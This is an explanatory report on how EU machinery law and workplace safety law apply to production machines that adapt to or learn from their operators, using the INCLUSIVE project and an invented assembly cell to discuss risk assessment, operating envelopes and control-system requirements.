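# EU machinery law and workplace safety law for production machines that adapt to their operators

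## The two directives, the law that replaces one of them, and the machines in question

Adaptive production machines change their screens, speed, movements or protective behaviour to suit the operator. Some follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Others use a model derived from data, and some of those continue learning in the factory. Two older European Union (EU) laws govern these machines. The Machinery Directive (Directive 2006/42/EC) sets the safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine in the EU. The Framework Directive (Directive 89/391/EEC) sets employers' general duties for the safety and health of their workers. The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, while the Framework Directive stays in force.

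The Framework Directive dates from 12 June 1989 and the first version of the Machinery Directive from 14 June 1989. Together they make the maker responsible for a machine's design and construction, and the employer responsible for the way people work with it. This division is easy to apply to a saw or a press, whose behaviour the maker settles before delivery. It is harder to apply to a machine whose behaviour depends on who is operating it, and harder still if the machine learns from that person.

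### What the manufacturer owes

According to the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024), the directive aims both to give people a high level of protection and to let machinery circulate freely on the EU market. The guide is not legally binding, but manufacturers, inspectors and certifiers use it to interpret the law.

Free circulation explains much of the Directive's form. If every country wrote its own design rules for presses, a manufacturer might have to build a different press for each. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) therefore replaces the national rules with a single list of essential requirements, set out in Annex I, that binds every manufacturer. Member states may not add to these requirements, duplicate them or contradict them, which lawyers call total harmonisation.

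Article 5 requires the manufacturer, before the sale, to make sure that the machine meets the essential requirements, have a technical file available, supply instructions, carry out the prescribed conformity assessment, draw up a declaration of conformity and fix the CE marking to the machine. Article 6 forbids member states to prohibit, restrict or impede the sale or first use of a machine that complies. Under Article 7, national authorities must treat a machine with the marking and the declaration as compliant. Manufacturers can also rely on harmonised standards, which are voluntary European standards. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a machine built to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

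The manufacturer must do all of this before placing the machine on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for payment or free of charge. Authorities keep their powers afterwards. Under Article 11, a member state must take a CE-marked machine off the market or restrict its sale if it finds that the machine is liable to endanger people even when they use it as intended or in a foreseeable way. But the file, the declaration and the marking all concern the machine as the manufacturer first supplied it, which is a problem if its behaviour changes later.

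Under the Machinery Directive, "manufacturer" includes anyone who designs or makes machinery for their own use. The Directive also treats several machines as one if someone arranges and controls them so that they work as an integral whole. A factory that buys a robot arm, a conveyor and a camera and joins them into a working cell has therefore made a machine, and it has a manufacturer's duties for that machine as well as its duties as an employer.

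### What the employer owes

The Framework Directive is based on a different article of the EU treaties, the one on protecting workers, and it leaves member states much more freedom. It sets minimum requirements that states must meet but may exceed, so an employer with plants in France and Germany can face stricter duties in one country than in the other. According to the Commission's guide, an employer's exact obligations are set out in national law.

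The Framework Directive lays down basic obligations for employers, and some for workers. It is the basis for a series of more specific directives, including the Work Equipment Directive (Directive 2009/104/EC), which covers the machines and tools that people use at work. The employer's duties last as long as people work with the machine, and have no single decisive moment comparable to placing on the market.

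Both directives are addressed to the member states, which must write national laws to carry them out, and companies must follow those laws rather than the directives themselves. For machine makers this ends in 2027, when the machinery directive is replaced by an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state. In *Machine head*, an overview for Irish lawyers, Murphy (2026) writes that differences between the national laws had caused trouble for manufacturers who sell in several countries. (Murphy is an in-house lawyer at the Irish arm of Pilz, a machine-safety company.) Employers will remain under national laws, so their duties will still vary from country to country.

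### Where the two laws meet

Product law that allows no national additions could easily conflict with worker-protection law that permits them. Under Article 15 of the Machinery Directive, member states keep the right to set whatever requirements they think necessary to protect people, and workers in particular, who use machinery, provided that these requirements do not lead to changes to the machine that the Directive does not provide for.

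The article's permission preserves the states' power to regulate what happens on the factory floor, which harmonised product rules might otherwise have taken away. The proviso prevents a state from bringing back its own design rules through factory law, for example by telling employers that they may use only presses with a certain extra guard. According to the Commission's guide, national rules may still cover subjects such as where a builder may put up a crane, the hours at which people may run lawnmowers, and the minimum age for operating certain machines.

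If a robot adjusts its speed to its operator, a member state could reserve it for trained workers, set a minimum age or limit the hours that anyone spends beside it. But if the robot complies with the Directive as supplied, the state could not demand a different sensor or insist that the manufacturer remove the learning function. Article 15 presupposes that the machine complies. The Commission advises users or authorities who doubt this to report the machine to the market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and to keep people safe in the meantime.

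Use is harder to distinguish from redesign when a rule concerns software than when it concerns guards or gearboxes. Suppose a national rule requires employers to turn off speed adaptation whenever an apprentice is at the machine. If the manufacturer has provided a switch for this, the rule governs use, and Article 15 allows it. If there is no switch, the employer can comply only by altering the machine, so the rule looks like an indirect design requirement. The same rule could be valid for one product and open to challenge for another. The Commission's guide gives little help here because none of its examples involves a software setting.

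Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces Article 15. It covers installation as well as use, and its proviso now bars national rules from allowing anyone to modify a machine in a way that is incompatible with the Regulation. Read literally, the new wording gives states slightly more room, because they might require a modification that is compatible with the Regulation. But Article 4 still forbids states to impede the sale or first use of a compliant machine for reasons that the Regulation covers, so a national demand for redesign will probably remain hard to defend.

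### The changeover on 20 January 2027

The Commission evaluated the Machinery Directive in 2018 and, according to Murphy, found it still relevant in general but in need of substantial updating for robotics, connected machines and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The Machinery Regulation makes some of these updates in its definitions: a safety component can be software, and an assembly that lacks only the software for its intended application already counts as machinery. Both points matter for machines that adapt through a program the maker may install last or sell separately.

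The Regulation has been in force since 19 July 2023, but most of it applies only from 20 January 2027, when it also repeals the Directive. (Some early documents give 14 January, a miscalculation that the EU corrected within a week of publication.) Manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the two laws, as the German certification company TÜV NORD explains in *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Machines that reach the market by 19 January 2027 must meet the Directive, and any that reach it later must meet the Regulation, even if they are the same model.

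Machines already on the market by then stay under the old requirements. Article 52 prevents member states from impeding further supply of machines that conformed to the Directive, so a dealer can still sell old stock in February 2027, and no owner has to upgrade a machine because the law has changed. However, since July 2023 the Regulation's procedures for dealing with dangerous products have applied to these older machines too, in place of Article 11 of the Directive.

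Certificates issued under the Directive also remain valid until they expire. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April 2026 meeting, a product with an old certificate must still comply with any new requirements that apply to it, such as those on AI or protection against digital tampering. A supplementary certificate can cover requirements that the old one does not.

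In January 2026 the machine-tool association CECIMO, in its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), urged the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027, the date of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The relevant standards were not due until late 2026, and companies feared having to comply twice. Industry associations also asked the Commission to delay the compulsory outside certification of certain safety systems that use machine learning until at least 24 months after it had finished its guidance on the subject. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, strongly opposed both requests. In April 2026 the Commission told its expert group that it foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity provisions "at present".

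The EU has not postponed the Machinery Regulation's starting date. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running list kept by a machine-safety software firm, had three entries at the end of July 2026: the correction of the dates, a set of emergency procedures for crises, and the 2026 amending regulation. The last of these, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but did not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date. RISE's *Webinar*, an announcement from the Swedish research institute in autumn 2026, still gives 20 January 2027. An article in the Spanish trade press, Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*,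 gives the same date for the duty to record every intervention in a machine's software, one of the provisions that industry had hoped to delay.

### The machines: the INCLUSIVE project

INCLUSIVE, an EU research project funded under Horizon 2020, illustrates well what adaptive machines are for. Its premise was that the screens and controls of modern machines have become so complicated that many people can hardly use them. Sabattini, Villani and colleagues (2017), in *Methodological Approach for the Design of a Complex Inclusive Human-Machine System*, name three groups in particular: older workers who know their trade but not computers, workers with physical or cognitive impairments, and workers with little training. Until then, these workers had to adapt to the machines, and the project aimed to reverse this.

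INCLUSIVE worked on three industrial cases. One was a woodworking machine used in small workshops, whose owners are often elderly. Its alarms identified a problem without explaining how to fix it, and the tool store shown on its screen did not update when someone changed a tool on the machine. Operators rarely opened the manual and instead called the service line or used unofficial shortcuts.

The project's robotic cell for bending metal panels was meant for a company in a developing country where people did most of the work by hand. Running it took coding skills, and untrained operators tended to choose the wrong tool, the wrong material thickness or the wrong air pressure. (A cell shipped straight to a customer outside the EU never reaches the EU market, so neither directive would govern that particular installation.)

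The remaining case was a labelling unit at a large bottling company. Operators had to clear misaligned neck labels in jog mode, in which the machine moves a little at a time under manual control, and newcomers often selected the wrong mode. They were also afraid of damaging something, especially when a supervisor stood nearby.

*Methodological Approach for the Evaluation of an Adaptive and Assistive Human-Machine System* (Sabattini, Villani and colleagues, 2018) calls the three parts of the remedy Measure, Adapt and Teach. Measurement starts before the work, with questionnaires about experience and tests of perception, thinking and physical ability. During the work, the system tracks bodily signs of mental strain, such as heart rate, skin conductance and pupil diameter, and signs of performance, such as mistakes and decision time. It uses these measurements to assign the operator a profile.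 It then adapts how much information the screen shows, whether the information comes as text, pictures or speech, and which tasks the operator may carry out. Teaching takes place partly in a simulation, before the operator uses the real machine, and partly on the job, through step-by-step guidance.

Sabattini and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the main directives for production machines were the Machinery Directive and the Framework Directive, with data protection as another field to watch. They are engineers and ergonomists, and they state this in one sentence without arguing for it, but it fits the legal sources. The Commission's guide puts the Framework Directive and the Work Equipment Directive first among the worker-protection laws that matter for the use of machinery.

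They also asked seven project partners what they hoped and feared from a machine that tracks its operator's heart rate and blood pressure and simplifies its interface when strain is high. The partners expected fewer mistakes and injuries, but feared that a wrong adaptation would add to the strain, that operators would feel watched, that the system might give a false impression of safety, and that risk would become complicated to predict. The opinions of seven insiders about a hypothetical machine cannot show how common such harms would be. But their worries concern both machinery law and workplace safety law, since predicting risk is primarily the manufacturer's job and workers feeling watched is a problem for the employer.

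### Three kinds of adaptation and two kinds of learning

Most of what INCLUSIVE changes is on the screen, but other machines adapt more than that. This report distinguishes three kinds of adaptation. Interface adaptation changes what the operator sees or may select, but not how the machine moves. Process adaptation changes the speed, pace, force or sequence of the work. Safety adaptation changes a safety function, which is a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. For example, a machine might adjust a protective distance according to the operator's behaviour.

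These are working labels that appear in neither the Directive nor the Regulation, and real machines can fall under more than one. In INCLUSIVE, for example, the system was meant to select the correct operating mode and the correct values for critical parameters automatically. On a panel bender, that means choosing the air pressure, which affects the bend as well as the display. An adaptation that changes only the screen can still be harmful, because a simplified display might leave out a warning that a novice needs. Process adaptation can also affect safety even when no safety function is changed. A faster robot needs more room to stop, so a distance that was adequate at the old speed may be too short.

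A machine can adapt to its operators without having learned anything, by following a rule such as "show the short menu to anyone with less than a month's experience". If it does use machine learning, it may contain a frozen model, which the manufacturer trained before delivery and which does not change afterwards. Such a machine still treats people differently because it receives different readings from them, but the same readings will produce the same response in its fifth year as on its first day. With in-service learning, data from use in the factory change how the machine responds to the same readings, so two units that were identical when they left the manufacturer can behave differently a year later. A manufacturer that retrains a model at its own premises and sends customers the new version is replacing one frozen model with another, and can test the new one before anybody works beside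 it.

The Machinery Regulation has its own term, "self-evolving behaviour", for certain machine-learning systems. The term is not among the 38 definitions in Article 3, and people in the field disagree on whether it covers frozen models.

### An example: the assembly cell

The following example is invented. In a production cell, a robot arm takes parts from a tray and hands them to an operator, who assembles them at a bench. One company builds the cell and sells it to another, which runs the factory and employs the operator. The cell simplifies its screen for novices. It also estimates the operator's strain from a wristband that measures heart rate, and slows the handovers when the estimate rises.

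In one variant, the cell also adjusts its protective distance, which is the distance from a person at which the robot slows or stops. An operator who always reaches in the same way gets a shorter distance, and one who makes sudden movements gets a longer one. A robot that stops less often produces more parts, but the operator's protection then depends on a prediction about how that operator will move.

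Each of these functions could run on a frozen model or with in-service learning:

| What adapts | With a frozen model | With in-service learning |
|---|---|---|
| Screen (interface adaptation) | The cell sorts operators into novices and experts by criteria fixed before delivery | The cell revises its idea of a novice from the mistakes it records on each shift |
| Handover speed (process adaptation) | A given heart rate always leads to the same speed | The link between heart rate and speed shifts as readings from this workforce accumulate |
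| Protective distance (safety adaptation) | The cell matches the operator to one of several patterns of movement, each with a set distance | The cell keeps changing the distance as it learns how this operator moves |

The law that governs a machine depends on its date of supply as well as its design. If the builder delivers one cell in December 2026 and another of the same model in February 2027, the Machinery Directive governs the first and the Machinery Regulation the second, even if both stand in the same hall. The employer's duties under the Framework Directive cover both.

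## The manufacturer's risk assessment when behaviour will change

Many essential requirements apply only to machines that present a particular hazard, so a manufacturer must first find out which hazards its machine has. Annex I of the European Union's Machinery Directive therefore begins by requiring a risk assessment. The manufacturer can hire a consultant to do it, but must make sure it is done and take the results into account when designing and building the machine.

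In the assembly cell, handover speed and protective distance depend on who is at the bench. If the cell also learns in service, the assessor has to judge behaviour that the cell has not yet developed.

### The five steps

General Principle 1 of Annex I requires the manufacturer to:

1. determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse;
2. identify the hazards that the machine can generate and the situations in which they could harm someone;
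3. estimate the risks from the severity of the possible injury or damage to health and the probability that it will occur;
4. evaluate whether those risks need reducing;
5. eliminate the hazards or reduce the risks, in a fixed order of priority.

The process is iterative because a protective measure can create a new hazard. When the cell slows down for a strained operator, a collision becomes less severe. But an operator used to the normal rhythm may reach for the part too early and put a hand in the arm's path. The manufacturer then has to go back to step 2.

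Under General Principle 2, a requirement applies only if the corresponding hazard exists when people use the machine under the conditions the manufacturer foresees, or in foreseeable abnormal situations. The exceptions are the general principles of safe design and the rules on marking and instructions, which apply to every machine. A foreseeable hazard counts even if it is absent at delivery. For example, if a cell is at first too slow to hurt anyone, but the manufacturer can foresee that it will learn to move faster, the requirements on moving parts apply from the start.

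Section 1.1.2(b) sets the order of measures for step 5. The European Commission's guide calls this order the "3-step method". The manufacturer must first eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through design. It must then take protective measures against the risks it cannot eliminate. It may rely on informing users about the remaining risks, and about any training or protective equipment they need, only after taking these two steps.

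The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the Machinery Regulation, lists several ways to make robots safe for people who work beside them. Light materials, rounded edges and built-in limits on speed and force are design measures. Sensors and software that keep the robot's behaviour safe are protective measures, as is a protective distance that adapts to the operator. The builder of the assembly cell may not use such a distance to make up for an arm it could have made lighter or slower.

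### What the manufacturer has to foresee

A machine's intended use is its use in accordance with the instructions, so the manufacturer defines that use by writing the instructions. For an adaptive machine, they should state which operators the machine is for, what it changes and within what range. Otherwise nobody can tell which of the machine's possible states the risk assessment covered.

A manufacturer can narrow the intended use, for instance by reserving the cell for operators with a month's training. But it cannot sensibly exclude speeds that the cell learns, because an operator who follows the manual is still using the machine as intended when the robot speeds up.

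Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that is not intended in the instructions but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". This definition covers only what people do, so drift in a learned model is a hazard of the machine, and the manufacturer cannot blame the user for it. An operator who works under a colleague's profile, or moves unnaturally to influence the model, is misusing the machine, and a manufacturer could predict much of this misuse. INCLUSIVE's woodworkers already used unofficial shortcuts on a machine that did not adapt to them. An operator with a production target also has a reason to look for settings that make the robot stop less often.

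Under section 1.1.2(c), the manufacturer must design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. This duty does not depend on past experience of misuse. Where appropriate, the instructions must also warn of wrong uses that experience has shown might occur. There is little experience with a new kind of adaptation, so these warnings may be limited for the first few years.

Section 1.1.2(a) requires measures that aim to eliminate any risk throughout the machine's "foreseeable lifetime", including transport, assembly, dismantling, disabling and scrapping. The Directive does not specify a number of years. The manufacturer must finish the assessment before delivery, but it has to cover the period afterwards too. For a frozen model, the main concern over time is whether the people and surroundings still resemble those in the training data. For in-service learning, the manufacturer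 also has to consider how the model could change after years of readings, and what happens when someone resets it. If a factory sells the cell second-hand, the new owner may receive a machine whose behaviour was learned from a different workforce. The assessment should cover moving the machine and setting it up again, since both are foreseeable.

The essential requirements are mandatory under General Principle 3, but if the state of the art makes their objectives impossible to meet, the manufacturer must design the machine to come as close to them as possible. The Directive does not define the state of the art. Recital 14 ties it to the time of construction and says that technical and economic requirements also count. A design that was good enough for a cell built in 2016 may therefore not be good enough for one built in 2026.

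General Principle 3 helps a manufacturer only where no available design meets the safety objective. Here the objective is to keep the arm from injuring the operator, and a fixed protective distance can achieve that with well-established methods. The manufacturer therefore cannot argue that its cell is as safe as the state of the art allows because nobody yet knows how to validate a model that keeps learning. Otherwise, choosing an unproven technique would lower the standard that the machine has to meet. A recital mentions economic requirements, which gives the manufacturer slightly more room, but a recital can only help to interpret the binding text and cannot override it.

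### Turning the limits into an operating envelope

Because nobody can test every state that a learning machine might reach, the manufacturer can instead set limits on speed, force, space and sequence that the machine may not exceed in any state, and then assess everything within them. These limits form the operating envelope. The Directive does not use the term, but the duty to determine the limits of the machinery provides a legal basis for it. General Principle 1 requires those limits to "include" intended use and foreseeable misuse, which allows for other limits as well.

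In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers of machines with learning capabilities should either plan out all the machines' potential future states in the initial risk assessment or "at least frame" them. Defining an operating envelope is one way to frame them.

The limits have to work in combination. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person can move towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and that the cell needs 0.1 seconds to react. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to brake from a speed of 0.5 metres per second, and proportionally more or less time from other speeds. To stop before contact, the cell needs a distance of at least

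distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + arm's speed × reaction time + ½ × arm's speed × braking time

At 0.5 metres per second this comes to 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075, or about 0.77 metres. The corresponding distance is about 0.44 metres at half that speed and 1.52 metres at double. (A real calculation would add allowances for sensor error and for the reach of an arm.)

If the manufacturer lets the speed vary between 0.25 and 1 metre per second and, separately, lets the protective distance vary between 0.44 and 1.52 metres, the cell could combine the highest speed with the shortest distance and hit the operator while staying within both ranges. The manufacturer therefore has to make the minimum distance depend on the speed, or set it for the highest speed the cell can reach.

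An envelope works well when the cell adapts its handover speed. If every speed up to the maximum is safe, a wrong estimate of the operator's strain may make the work unpleasant or slow, but it will not cause a dangerous collision. For the protective distance, the calculated minimum of 0.77 metres already assumes that the operator might lunge at the robot, so the cell can safely learn to keep a longer distance. If the manufacturer wants to go below 0.77 metres on the prediction that a particular operator will never lunge, the envelope no longer protects the operator when that prediction is wrong. The manufacturer then has to show that the prediction is reliable enough, which is much harder.

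The envelope should also limit how quickly the behaviour can change, because an arm that changes speed abruptly from one handover to the next may startle the operator even if both speeds are safe. It must cover the learning process as well as the result. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the outcomes. A cell that learns this way next to a person will try some bad movements, and all of them must stay inside the envelope.

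The envelope is useful in the assessment only if it applies regardless of what the model has learned, so the control system must be designed to prevent the learning function from changing it. The manufacturer should also state the envelope's limits in the instructions, since they help to define the intended use and let the employer know what behaviour to expect.

### Four hazards of the assembly cell

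The table applies steps 2 and 5 to the version of the cell that adapts its screen, its speed and its protective distance.

| What goes wrong | How it could injure someone | Measures, in the order of section 1.1.2(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified operator: a novice starts work while an expert's profile is still active | The short menu leaves out a warning, the parts come too fast, and the robot stops later than it should | Design: make the expert's settings safe for a novice too. Protection: return to the most cautious profile whenever someone leaves the bench. Information: explain how to change profiles |
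| Wrong strain reading: a loose wristband reports a calm heart rate | The robot keeps its pace, and a tired operator fumbles a part or puts a hand in the arm's path | Design: make the top speed safe without any reading. Protection: slow down if a reading is missing or implausible. Information: show how to fit and check the wristband |
| Drift in speed: after months of learning, the same heart rate leads to faster handovers | The arm needs more room to stop than the protective distance allows | Design: set a maximum speed that learning cannot change. Protection: monitor the actual speed and stop the arm if it is too high. Information: tell the employer what to check and how often |
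| Gaming: an operator moves with exaggerated care for a few shifts to earn a shorter distance, then works normally | The operator makes a sudden movement and the robot is too close to stop | Design: set a minimum distance that assumes a sudden movement. Protection: lengthen the distance at once when movements change. Information: warn against trying to influence the setting |

Only drift depends on in-service learning. A cell with a frozen model can also mistake one person for another, act on a bad reading or respond to behaviour that an operator is faking. But learning makes these errors last longer. A false heart rate causes a frozen model to set the wrong speed only while the reading is false, whereas a learning model may learn from the reading and apply what it learned to later shifts, after someone has tightened the wristband.

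Sensors often give bad readings for ordinary reasons. The impact assessment cites a French environment ministry study of accidents in industrial automation, which found that malfunctions accounted for more than half of the accidents related to sensors. In 66% of those cases the cause was human error, poor maintenance, insufficient connectivity or a lack of cleaning. The study did not cover wristbands, but sweat, loose straps and flat batteries are similar problems, and a manufacturer could hardly claim they were unforeseeable.

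Step 3 requires an estimate of probability, and small probabilities add up over a machine's lifetime. Suppose that operators change three times a day on 220 days a year, and that one change in 200 leaves the old profile active. The cell will then use the wrong operator's profile about three times a year, or 33 times in ten years. Few assessors would accept that rate if a novice could lose a finger as a result.

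A manufacturer can estimate the probability of misidentification by watching people use the cell. No comparable trial before delivery can show how likely a model is to drift into a dangerous state in its fourth year in a factory the manufacturer has never seen. The best solution is usually to limit the severity of any harm that drift could cause. If the arm cannot move fast enough or press hard enough to injure anyone, the manufacturer does not need a precise probability of drift.

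### Does the Directive already cover machines that learn?

Before the EU adopted the Machinery Regulation, its institutions, industry and national authorities argued about whether the Directive needed new requirements for such machines. Industry associations, standardisation experts and trade unions thought it did not, as did the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other interests in EU lawmaking. They wanted new standards rather than new law, arguing that the Directive was technology-neutral and should stay that way.

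The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) explains that a technology-neutral law sets the safety requirements and leaves the technical solution to the manufacturer. Under this approach, a machine's arm must not injure the operator, whether an engineer or a model sets its speed. The approach had considerable support. In the Commission's earlier evaluation, most of those consulted believed that the Directive took sufficient account of innovation to a moderate or large extent.

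The opposing view comes mainly from the European Commission. In February 2020 it published a report on the safety and liability implications of AI, the internet of things and robotics. According to the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, that report found gaps in EU product safety law, particularly the Machinery Directive. It named autonomy, opacity, dependence on data and software updates among the new challenges.

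In its impact assessment, the Commission doubted that manufacturers could fully assess the risks of a machine that learns and adapts in use before selling it, because its operation could develop beyond what the designer considered in the original risk assessment. The Commission also found that the Directive did not require control systems to prevent unsafe and unpredictable outcomes of learning. Some market surveillance authorities added that the Directive did not explicitly require manufacturers to supply test procedures for such machines or to give authorities access to source code.

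The Directive does not expressly cover the matters raised in the complaints about test procedures and source code. The complaint about control systems is overstated, because section 1.2.1 already forbids uncontrolled changes in a machine's parameters where these may lead to hazardous situations. The doubt about risk assessment is the most serious objection, but it concerns what manufacturers are able to do rather than what the law requires. Article 5 requires them to meet the essential requirements before the sale, with no exception for machines that are hard to assess. If a manufacturer cannot work out whether its learning cell will be safe, it must restrict the learning until it can, or not sell the cell in that form.

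The Commission reached much the same conclusion later in the impact assessment. It wrote that by the time of sale, the manufacturer must have done everything needed to prevent the machine from later becoming harmful to users. Where learning affects safety, the manufacturer should supervise the learning phase. This is hard to reconcile with a model that keeps changing the protective distance in a customer's factory, unless fixed limits make the changes harmless.

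The critics have a better point about the word "foreseeable". The builder of the cell can foresee that its behaviour will change without being able to foresee how. The Directive does not settle whether knowing that it will change is enough to bring every later state into the assessment. A strict authority could hold that it is, and that the builder must therefore set limits, while a lenient one could accept an assessment of the states the builder thought likely. The strict reading fits better with the aim of eliminating risk throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime, but a manufacturer could not know in advance which reading an authority would adopt.

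This uncertainty can affect what standards cover. The committees that write them include industry, authorities, unions and consumer groups, and they tend to settle on the minimum that the law requires. If members disagree about whether the law covers a risk, the standard may leave it out. National authorities told the Commission that this was why the law had to change first.

The impact assessment gives an example from cybersecurity. The Directive requires control systems to withstand "external influences". A workshop run by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, concluded that the Directive covers cyber attacks, but only after long discussion among experts. The Commission took the length of the debate as proof that the text was unclear. Similarly, the Directive's general wording covers learning but gives manufacturers little help in working out exactly what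 to do.

Too little detail can also keep a product off the market. A French maker of autonomous farm robots told the Commission that it was supplying only a few prototypes because it did not know how to make its product compliant. Its difficulty was with autonomous operation rather than learning, but a builder of learning machines could easily have the same problem. But a few manufacturers estimated the one-off cost of major changes to the requirements on new technologies at up to 8% of annual turnover on average, which helps to explain why industry preferred to keep the law unchanged.

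### What the accident data can show

The impact assessment contains no evidence that learning machines are injuring people despite complying with the Directive. Such injuries would be strong evidence of a gap. The assessment's discussion of machine learning mentions no accidents, and it acknowledges that nobody tracks workplace accidents with industrial robots at EU level. It attributes some of these accidents to robot malfunctions and others to human mistakes, such as entering a fenced-off area while the robot is running, but gives no numbers for either.

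The Commission's case for new rules on machines that learn rested on reasoning about what might go wrong. It had much better evidence for some older hazards. To support a new requirement on overhead power lines, it cited eight serious or fatal accidents in France in 2019 in which farm machinery touched a live line, and named the types of machine involved.

The impact assessment also uses figures from Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, but they are of little help. The system had listed 138 machinery products since 2017, of which 60 were on the Directive's list of high-risk machines: 37 brush cutters, 11 circular saws, eight vehicle lifts and four log splitters. None of those 60 is the kind of machine that adapts to its operator. Between 2010 and 2019, 88% of the alerts concerned consumer products, so a dangerous robot cell in a factory could easily go unnoticed. The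 alerts also don't count injuries, and the Commission could not find out how many accidents the listed products had caused or what share of all machines failed to comply.

None of this shows that learning machines are safe. According to the same document, manufacturers were using AI in only a few ways in 2021, so one would expect few accidents even if the machines were quite dangerous. To settle the question, accident records would have to include whether the machine adapted to its operator, which profile was active, and what the model had learned by then. Someone would also have to count the hours people work with such machines, since the same number of accidents indicates a higher risk when those hours are fewer. If a model keeps learning in service after an accident and nobody has saved its earlier state, the evidence can be lost.

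### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The Machinery Regulation keeps the five steps and also requires the manufacturer to assess hazards that may arise during the machine's lifecycle from the intended evolution of its "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". This duty covers only hazards that are foreseeable when the manufacturer places the machine on the market. Mahler considers the treatment of self-evolving behaviour one of the Regulation's central features and calls the update necessary.

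The European Commission described the planned change as a clarification that should bring manufacturers no additional cost. It said that diligent manufacturers who already carried out complete risk assessments would only need to get to know the new text. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the Commission likewise promises to keep changes to the safety requirements to "the strict minimum". The Commission is largely right about risk assessment, although its position is odd given that it had just reported gaps in the Directive. A manufacturer that has to identify the hazards its machine can generate, and aim to eliminate risk throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime, already has to consider what the machine will learn.

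The Regulation is less demanding than the plan in the impact assessment. The Commission wanted to allow a machine on the market only if it was technically feasible to foresee all potential risks during its whole life cycle. The adopted wording covers only foreseeable hazards. It is therefore still unclear under the new law how far ahead a manufacturer must look when it knows that a machine's behaviour will change but not how.

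The word "intended" creates a new difficulty. The builder of the cell intends it to learn a suitable handover speed for each operator, but does not intend the speed to creep upwards because of a loose wristband. Read in isolation, the new duty would cover the useful learning but not the harmful drift. However, the general duty to identify the hazards that the machine can generate still applies, whatever the manufacturer intended. The sensible reading is that the new duty adds to the general one without narrowing it. For a cell with a frozen model, the new duty changes little, however the dispute over "self-evolving" is resolved, because the model does not evolve after delivery.

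The added duty matters more for enforcement than for the substance of the law. If the builder delivers a learning cell in December 2026 without having considered what it might learn, an inspector must first argue that the Directive's general wording requires the builder to do so. For a cell delivered in February 2027, the inspector can cite an express duty and ask to see that part of the assessment. The committees that write standards will also find it harder to omit the subject.

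## Keeping adaptation within safe limits in the control system

An operating envelope protects people only if the machine cannot leave it. In the assembly cell, this depends on the control system, which consists of the sensors, electronics and software that determine when and how the arm moves. Four essential requirements in Annex I of the EU Machinery Directive apply most directly to this system: section 1.2.1 on the reliability of control systems, 1.2.3 on starting and on changes in operating conditions, 1.3.6 on machines that work under varying conditions, and 1.3.7 on moving parts. None of them mentions learning, so a builder has to work out how they apply when a learned model sets the speed or the protective distance.

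### Faults and errors

Section 1.2.1 requires manufacturers to design control systems that prevent hazardous situations. A control system must withstand the stresses of operation and external influences. Faults in its hardware or software, errors in its logic and foreseeable human errors must not lead to a hazardous situation.

Suppose the cell detects people with a camera and a trained model, and the model fails to recognise an operator bending over the parts tray. Section 1.2.1 covers this failure because it opens with a general duty to prevent hazardous situations, and an arm swinging towards a person the control system has not detected is plainly one. The builder might argue that this is neither a fault nor an error of logic, since no component has broken and the program has run as built, but the general duty applies either way.

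It is harder to say what the builder should do about it. The European Commission's guide to the Directive suggests several techniques, including redundancy, so that a single failure does not disable the protection, and automatic monitoring, which stops the machine when something fails. These work well when components break. A controller can detect the missing signal from a severed cable, but a model that wrongly classifies the bench as empty still produces a normal signal. Two copies of the same model will also miss the same bending operator. The guide mentions technical diversity as a way to stop both channels failing for the same reason. In the cell, the second channel could be a laser scanner, which measures the distance to any object without needing to recognise it as a person.

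### What counts as an "uncontrolled" change

Section 1.2.1 also requires that a machine's parameters not change "in an uncontrolled way" where this may lead to hazardous situations. The Directive does not define this phrase, which matters more for adaptive machines than any other in its control requirements.

"Uncontrolled" must cover some changes that the control system commands. On the narrowest reading, it would cover only changes the system did not command, such as a rise in pressure when a valve sticks. A learned change would then always be controlled, because the control system makes it, and a builder could satisfy the requirement with any software, however dangerous the speeds it set.

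Section 1.2.3 allows some machines to change their operating conditions without anyone intervening. The widest reading of "uncontrolled" would conflict with this, because it would cover every change that no person decided on, including the adjustments of an ordinary thermostat.

A third possibility is that a change is controlled if the manufacturer could have predicted the new value. A frozen model might pass this test in principle, because the same readings always produce the same response. In-service learning would fail it, even if it only moved the handover speed between two harmless values. In that case, however, the prohibition would not apply, because the change could not lead to a hazardous situation.

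The best reading is that a parameter changes in a controlled way if something reliable keeps it within limits that the manufacturer has assessed as safe. Section 1.2.6, on power failures, has almost the same wording, which the Commission's guide explains there as keeping pressure, temperature and similar parameters "within safe limits". On this reading, the builder needs to know that the cell cannot select a dangerous speed, but does not need to know in advance which speeds it will select.

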